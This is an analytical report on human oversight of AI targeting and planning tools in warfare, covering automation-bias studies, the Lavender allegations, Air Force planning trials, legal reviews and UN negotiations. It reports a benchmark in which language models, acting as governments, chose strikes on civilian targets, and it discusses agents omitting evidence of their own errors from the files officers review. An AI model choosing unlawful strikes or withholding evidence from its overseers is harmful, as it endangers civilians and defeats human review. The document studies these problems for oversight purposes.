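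### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the usual military example of people trusting a machine too much. A Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that its system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

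*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado noted that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their training discouraged them from using it.

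*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. Teaching operators to be more sceptical of machines in general would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

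### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested for both errors in roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

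In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers actually decided at random whether the advice was right, so someone who always followed it would have been right only about half the time.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had got every practice round right switched less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than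 those who had got none right (over 25%).

These differences are modest, and switching isn't the same as automation bias, because a person who switches may be correcting a mistake. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

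Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the study counts any unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection and seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The paper describes the test as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the tally for cadets contains 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind.

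The result on automation bias is more reliable, though it covers a narrow case. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so the two groups may differ in more than training. The study measured only errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the machine never flagged it. Errors of omission matter a great deal for a program that shows an officer five vehicles out of forty.

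The experiment also lasted only ten rounds, with no feedback after the practice, so participants could not build up trust in a tool that was usually right. Such trust can be a problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

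### One hundred recommendations an hour

Suppose a program recommends 100 targets an hour, ten of them wrong, and one reviewer must approve or reject each, which allows 36 seconds per target. The reviewer catches three of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 90 sound ones, or 4.5 an hour on average.

- Wrong targets approved: 10 − 3 = 7
- Sound targets approved: 90 − 4.5 = 85.5
- Share of approved targets that are wrong: 7 ÷ 92.5 = 7.6%

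Without review, 10% of the attacks would have been mistaken. The reviewer has prevented three mistaken attacks an hour, saving the people who would have died in them, but has approved the other seven.

This reviewer's record would also be misleading. Of the 7.5 recommendations the reviewer rejected each hour, 4.5 were sound, so a superior who later checked the rejections would find that the program had been right in 60% of them and might reasonably tell the reviewer to interfere less.

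Improving the program makes attacks safer but can make the human review nearly worthless. Suppose only one recommendation in 100 is now wrong. The reviewer has learned to expect sound recommendations and catches only one in ten of the wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of approved targets would then be wrong, but almost all of that improvement would come from the software. Over ten hours, the reviewer would catch one wrong target and reject about 50 sound ones.

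Real targeting staffs are under pressure to move in this direction. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Much of the work Maven replaced was probably routine, such as moving data between systems, but some of the people in the 2003 cell were also in a position to notice that something looked wrong.

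### Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly worked alongside Habsora in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of cases and found Lavender wrong in about 10% of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

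The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of how long approvals took and what the analysts looked at.

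The two accounts place the human failure, if there was one, at different points. If the officers were right, one person could have approved up to 180 names an hour, using a check that would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male aid worker or a man with the same name as a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision came earlier, when a commander chose a threshold and so decided how many mistakes to tolerate. An investigator can hold the commander responsible for that decision, but it set a general rule, and the commander may never have considered the individual people it applied to.

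### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies build a tool in about two weeks, and military operators then use it in a simulated battle. The second trial, in 2025, called for plans, or "courses of action", for striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

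Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the programme, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and concluded that people would still have to check the plans. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier. In an official account, the U.S. Department of War described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that a single adjustment to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

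The same account describes two companies' tools that each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 36 seconds each, one person would need 60 hours to check 6,000 solutions. Commanders will carry out only a few, so nobody has to check them all, but officers must then rely on software or a quick glance to choose which ones to read closely.

Results improved in the third trial. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute and 97% of their plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one algorithm produced more plans than the humans and made fewer errors. Henley's figures compare the best software with typical human performance, in a simulation where staff had to add the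 weather by hand, but the gap is large.

These figures weaken the assumption that a human check always improves a plan. If the software's plans are viable 97% of the time, an officer who changes many of them may do more harm than good. But checking a plan is a different skill from writing one in 19 minutes, and an experienced officer may notice a flaw in a plan they could not have written. The trials could have measured how often this happened, but the Air Force's published accounts do not give the number of flawed plans caught or sound plans rejected.

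Later trials have not filled this gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a follow-on experiment in May 2026. Early data again showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way in July. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports results from another DASH trial in September on operators' workload and cooperation between the Air Force and the Space Force.

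*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which one team used Donovan, a planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. The plan it produced looked reasonable but did not account for limits on resources, and the team based its thinking on that plan. Thirty minutes into play, they realised it would not work, yet one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

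In another exercise that month, students wrote American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack and left out Taiwan. The AI left it out too, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. This looks like an error of omission, the kind the aircraft experiments could not measure, although the students might have made it without any AI. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the first game shows that a team can discover a flaw in a machine's plan and still find it hard to abandon the plan.

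### Illegal strikes in simulated wars

Approvers have a harder job if the software sometimes recommends attacks that the law forbids. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often three language models chose such attacks in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. In each turn, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions. These included diplomacy, cyber operations, and strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp), and five "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as power stations.

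Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model:

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

Strikes on civilian targets violate the principle of distinction. The models also tolerated more harm as the conflicts went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties expected from a strike on each civilian and dual-use target, based on past attacks of the same kind. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

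The benchmark does not show how a military planning system would behave. The models acted as governments, with no human adviser or legal instructions, and the list of options included a refugee camp, which a real planning tool presumably would not offer. All three models are also old. The clearest finding is that the models differed, so a military's choice of model for a planning tool will affect how often its staff have to stop an illegal recommendation.

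An approval step would probably catch strikes on plainly civilian targets more easily than illegal strikes on dual-use targets. In a simulation, six countries each take up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 choices, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. Recommendations this rare are easy to miss in a long list, but an alert officer would reject one labelled "refugee camp" at once. Dual-use strikes were at least five times as common with every model. The legality of each depends on the military advantage and the harm to civilians, and an officer would need far longer than 36 seconds to judge that.

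### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a combined human-machine system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

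Entropy is zero if we already know the result and one bit for a fair coin toss. Suppose Z is the final action (attack or don't attack) and Y is the program's classification (target or not a target). The human's share of causal responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the program's classification. The share is 0 if the person always follows the program, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person's decisions have no connection with the program's output. In the general version of the formula, Y stands for everything the machine does, including what its sensors detect and how it analyses that data.

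Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that detects and classifies objects while a person decides whether to attack. They assume that the person is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has a separate source of information. The result depends mostly on whether the person or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. They score each on how far apart targets and other objects appear to it, in standard deviations. If the machine's score is more than twice the person's, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If the machine's score is less than a third of the person's, the person is almost fully responsible.

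The person in this model makes the final decision on every attack and can overrule the machine in either direction. The human share is still small, because a rational person with poor information will nearly always defer to a better-informed machine. The share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only veto it. However, that result depends on leaving time out of the model, and the two arrangements differ most when the person runs out of time.

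To apply the formula to the hurried reviewer, suppose the program examines 1,000 vehicles an hour and recommends attacking 100. The reviewer approves 92.5% of those recommendations and never attacks anything else. The outcome is certain for the 900 vehicles the program leaves out. For the 100 it recommends, a 92.5% chance of approval has an entropy of 0.384 bits, so H(Z | Y) is 0.1 × 0.384 = 0.038 bits. The reviewer attacks 9.25% of all vehicles, so H(Z) is 0.445 bits. The reviewer's share is therefore 0.038 ÷ 0.445, or about 9%.

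That seems a fair summary of how little the reviewer does, but the measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A perfect reviewer who rejected all ten wrong targets and approved all 90 sound ones would score only about 11%, while one who tossed a coin for every recommendation would score about 35%. The formula measures only how much a person changes the outcome, so the score alone cannot show whether control is poor or judgement is good.

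Douer and Meyer treat some causal responsibility as a requirement for meaningful control, but they do not argue that it is enough. Their model is useful mainly as a warning about blame. If an officer's share of causal responsibility is close to zero, an inquiry that holds the officer fully responsible for a mistaken attack punishes someone who had little influence over it. Douer and Meyer also conclude that a person contributes most by having information or abilities that the machine lacks, which affects how an approval step should be designed.

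### When an agent assembles the evidence

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents built on language models remove much of the human's judgement before the approval step begins. The paper focuses on data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radars, intercepted messages and other sources into one picture.

Suppose a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. Older software could look only for conditions that programmers had specified in advance. An agent can work out for itself that a patch of blue seen by three cameras matches the hostage's clothes. Davidovic identifies four features that make this possible, and thinks each one moves a decision from people to the machine:

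- Initiative: the agent decides when to collect more data, which sensor to use and when to ask a human.
- Interpretation: it decides what ambiguous reports mean, and also what its own instructions mean.
- Goal-directed behaviour: it breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.
- Dynamic memory: it draws on earlier observations, so it may treat two situations differently when they look the same to its operator.

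Davidovic proposes a deliberately modest standard for human judgement in an attack. A person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation for why the attack happened. She argues that when a missile hits one truck and not another, the explanation usually lies in the data and how someone interpreted it. If an AI agent interpreted the data, the explanation is mostly about the agent, even if an officer gave the final approval.

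She compares the officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but we would explain the mistake by what the police officer left out.

Suppose that in six of the ten wrong cases among the 100 recommendations, the agent left the evidence of its mistake out of the file. A reviewer with unlimited time who read every file perfectly could catch only the other four. If that reviewer rejected no sound targets, 6 of the 96 approved targets, or about 6%, would still be wrong, which is only slightly better than the hurried reviewer's 7.6%.

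Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that sets its own subgoals and changes its plans will end up so far from what its developers intended that their intentions can't explain a particular attack. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She thinks it does too much too quickly for that, so people would need another AI to monitor it and would then be judging that system's reports. The third is that a human still makes the final decision, which she answers with the prosecutor example.

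The police officer in the prosecutor example is human, which also raises a difficulty for the argument. Commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to collect, what to believe and what to leave out. On Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control, no single person needs all the information. If filtering by others made a commander's judgement ineffective, most commanders in history lacked effective judgement too. Davidovic could reply that a human analyst's judgement is still human judgement, and that a commander can question the analyst and a court can punish them. That seems right, but then the main loss when an AI system does the filtering is in accountability and the ability to check the work, and good records might restore part of both.

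The standard also shifts during the argument. Human judgement must first be a key part of the explanation, then only some part of it, while the police example depends on the "primary determinant" of the outcome. An officer who looks at an agent's file, orders a fresh drone flight and calls off the attack is clearly part of the explanation for what happened, even if the agent found the truck. The argument is strongest when the officer can see only what the agent selects, and much weaker when the officer can open the original video or send someone to look.

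Some of the agent's initiative is also a design choice. Davidovic argues that even fixed rules about when to consult a human would need a language model to interpret them. That is true of a rule such as "ask if you are unsure", but not of a lock in ordinary software that blocks a fire order until a person enters a code. The paper itself recommends building in controls that no language model interprets. Such a lock can guarantee that the agent stops, but not that the file the officer sees is complete.

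Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as their main safeguard where it has no real effect, invest in better testing and oversight of the agents, and limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. It is uncertain how widely armed forces use such agents for data fusion. Davidovic found no public evidence, for example, that Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management system that does similar work, is built around a language model. Her argument applies most directly to systems like Agent Network, whose agents continuously search intelligence and present the results to commanders.

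### Designs that improve review

The evidence best supports giving reviewers a way to check recommendations themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite G. Romeo and D. Conti's 2025 review of automation bias research, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Douer and Meyer's model also supports this, since the human share grows when a person has useful information of their own. Independent checking also addresses part of Davidovic's argument. For the list of suspected command posts, it would mean showing the officer both the score and drone footage that the program did not select.

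Asking people to form a view before they see the machine's is promising but less well tested. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend it because their team became attached to Donovan's plan so early. In the aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before receiving advice, and cadets then followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But no group saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order helped. It would also use up much of the time the software was meant to save, because officers would have to assess every target from scratch.

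Explanations can help, but Kahn and colleagues warn that ones that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer who reads that a building "matches known command posts" may feel better informed without having learned anything that could reveal a mistake.

A tool's test results seem to help people who have learned to use them. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), while the label made almost no difference to the young civilians. The researchers had randomised the advice, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim that had no real testing behind it. Such a label protects users only if the testing was real and resembled the conditions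 they face.

Training probably helps as well, though the evidence does not show which kind. The cadets did better than the civilians even after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores. Officer training might explain the difference, but so might the kind of person West Point admits. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest having planners make a model fail during their training so that they learn where it breaks down. The advice is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it in a controlled trial.

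Slowing the pace should also matter, since participants in the nine-country experiment switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time and also hid more features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. If each target gets six minutes of attention, one reviewer can handle ten targets an hour, and handling 100 an hour would take ten reviewers.

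A log of approvals is not enough to judge a particular reviewer, because careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly everything when the program is good. A unit could test a reviewer by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a weapon, and counting how many the reviewer stops. Within a few shifts, it would be able to identify a reviewer who stopped only three out of ten. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check.

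## What do states and international bodies require?

An officer who orders a strike must obey international humanitarian law whether the target came from a scout, a decision-support program or a weapon's own sensors. But most government rules on design, testing and approval apply only to weapons, not to software that gives advice, and the strictest apply only to autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's approval process

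The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense gives the armed services duties that should make such judgment possible. They must:

- test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- design it to complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else to stop or ask for further input;
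- use technology and data that the relevant staff can understand and audit;
- give operators clear controls;
- train the operators and certify that they have the training;
- have lawyers review the planned purchase or modification.

The rule on time and area would affect the drone swarm that reaches a tank formation after the tanks have scattered. If pursuing individual tanks took the drones outside the area their commander had in mind, they would have to break off the attack or contact an operator.

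Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

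Four groups of weapons do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

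The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to weapons that target equipment, not people. A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base is exempt from the senior review, but one that selects attacking infantry and fires at them is not.

In the highway example, none of this applies to the program that only lists likely rocket launchers. A version that sends a munition at Vehicle 17 once an officer approves has to meet the requirements for design, testing, training and legal review, but it does not need the senior officials' approval if it counts as semi-autonomous. A version that attacks after a 30-second veto window needs both rounds of approval, because hunting launchers on a highway is not local defence. A version that includes such a mode also needs both rounds, even if the unit never switches it on.

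How officials classify a weapon therefore matters a great deal. The Department of Defense expects officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Investigators can use that record after an accident, though the public would not normally see it.

Decision-support software still has to follow the department's AI principles of February 2020, which apply to its AI in general. They require staff to remain responsible for how they use AI, to understand how it was developed, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are sensible but broad, and they do not require the three senior officials to review a targeting program, however many strikes it influences.

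All these requirements come from the January 2023 text. The White House ordered an update, and the deadline for it passed by the end of September 2026, so a developer would need to check the current version before relying on any of the exemptions.

### What Congress has asked for

The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have mostly demanded information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 required the Pentagon to notify them of changes to the directive, and the 2025 act required regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

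In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced a bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", the phrase that American diplomats have resisted for conventional weapons. The bill did not pass. As a statute, it would have bound later administrations until Congress repealed it, whereas a new defense secretary can replace a directive.

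### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

In its 2022 policy on defence AI, the British government opposed systems that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes these statements difficult to test. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a rulebook that covers AI across the department, so British decision-support software must also comply with it.

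NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. They closely resemble the American principles and also apply to AI of any kind. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each ally decides what the principles require of a particular system.

China told the UN experts in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, which is the usual reading, the prohibition would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build, and adding an off switch would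 exempt a weapon from it.

Russia holds that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how its own forces keep control of them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russian diplomats again cited a 2024 paper in which Russia argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither China nor Russia appears to have published an approval process as detailed as the American one, so outsiders know their diplomatic positions much better than their internal rules.

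### Does advisory software need a weapon review?

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

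A reviewer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. To review a munition that finds its own targets, lawyers need engineers to tell them how often it confuses a launcher with a crane, and in what weather and terrain. Each state conducts its own reviews, and the treaty does not require it to publish them or submit them to an international body.

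The munition clearly needs a review, whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Lawyers disagree about the headquarters program that only recommends targets. Those who would exempt it can point out that it applies no force and that the officer who acts on its advice is already bound by law. They can also ask where reviews would stop, since maps, radios and weather forecasts also inform attacks.

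But the treaty's phrase "means or method of warfare" is wider than "weapon", and an army that lets software nominate most of its targets has arguably adopted a new method of choosing whom to attack. The practical argument for reviewing such software is even stronger. A program that mistakes fuel tankers for launchers will repeat the error wherever the army uses it, but each officer will see only one case at a time, so testing before deployment is the best chance to find the pattern. It therefore makes sense to review programs that nominate particular objects or people for attack, but not those that only supply background information, though states have not agreed on this distinction.

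### The text of 4 September 2026

The UN's group of governmental experts, which the Netherlands chaired, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report sets out "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. These elements are an agreed basis for a later document and are not yet binding.

The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, the experts exclude cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

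That exclusion removes many guided weapons from the definition. When a submarine captain fires a homing torpedo at a frigate the crew has been following, the captain has chosen both the ship and the moment, so the torpedo seems to fall outside the definition even though nobody can recall it. A torpedo that searches closed waters and attacks the first submarine it finds would fall inside. By the same reasoning, a munition that an officer sends at Vehicle 17 seems to fall outside the definition, while one sent to destroy any launcher before dark seems to fall inside.

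The wording changed during the negotiations. The November 2024 draft referred to components that enable a system to "identify and/or select" a target and engage it (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a weapon might have counted if it did only one of the first two tasks. The final text lists identifying, selecting and engaging. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from that December, also referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the final text does not.

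The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the loss of those two words could matter a great deal. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he explains that functional integration limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. A weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may analyse the image and any of several weapons may attack, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

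On a literal reading, a program that never fires anything might count as a component of an autonomous weapon because it can supply one with data. Sari points out that states might then have to review the program under Article 36, and that it is unclear whether the experts intended this. While the vehicle detector's output goes only to an officer who decides what to attack, a human intervenes between the detection and the strike, and the definition should not apply. If the army connects the same detector to a network that includes munitions able to act on its output, the case for treating it as part of a weapon is much stronger, even when officers approve every attack.

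The experts list human control measures that would help states comply with existing law. Forces should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and models, and they cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

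These measures resemble the limits that Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020. They would let a weapon choose its own targets within those limits, without requiring a person to approve each attack. They also let each state set important quantities such as duration and area, since "suitable" could mean ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea or ten hours over a province.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it does not reflect all the progress the experts had made. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the head of Stop Killer Robots, who accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Even so, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more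 than 70 states that accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiation, up from the 42 that had joined a statement to that effect a year earlier.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged the experts to keep a draft ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposed two additions:

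- a ban on autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers, or whose target profile otherwise represents people;
- a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks. It might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert's more basic moral objection that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

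The proposed ban depends on what triggers an autonomous weapon, regardless of who it kills. A munition triggered by tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew, but one triggered by the crew after they have climbed out would be banned. This rule is easier to verify than one about intentions, and it protects soldiers when they are most likely to be surrendering.

The rule about military objectives addresses things whose status can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank does not become civilian in that way. Under this rule, an army could send an autonomous weapon after the rocket launchers on the highway, but not after commercial trucks carrying shells. An officer could still order a strike on the trucks. The rule suits image classifiers, which are best at recognising types of vehicle.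 It would restrict some armies more than others, though, because an army could not use autonomous weapons against a militia that fights from ordinary pickup trucks.

The experts did not adopt the ban on targeting people, and the text's call to limit types of target is much vaguer than the ICRC's rule. The final version also no longer includes the ban on unpredictable weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that this ban had broad support, and that the experts had only restated general principles because they could not agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions. Since then, Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's website on 3 December, has called for a specific ban on weapons that target people.

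### The November Review Conference

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

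The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, they told the experts to keep working until 2028 and to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The result lies between the proposals that states had brought to Geneva:

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
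|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

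*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss government statement that calls the mandate "a significant step forward". Switzerland chaired the conference, so it had reason to welcome any agreement. The description is fair in one respect, because the experts were previously allowed only to list elements and can now write a complete text. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The group counts 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

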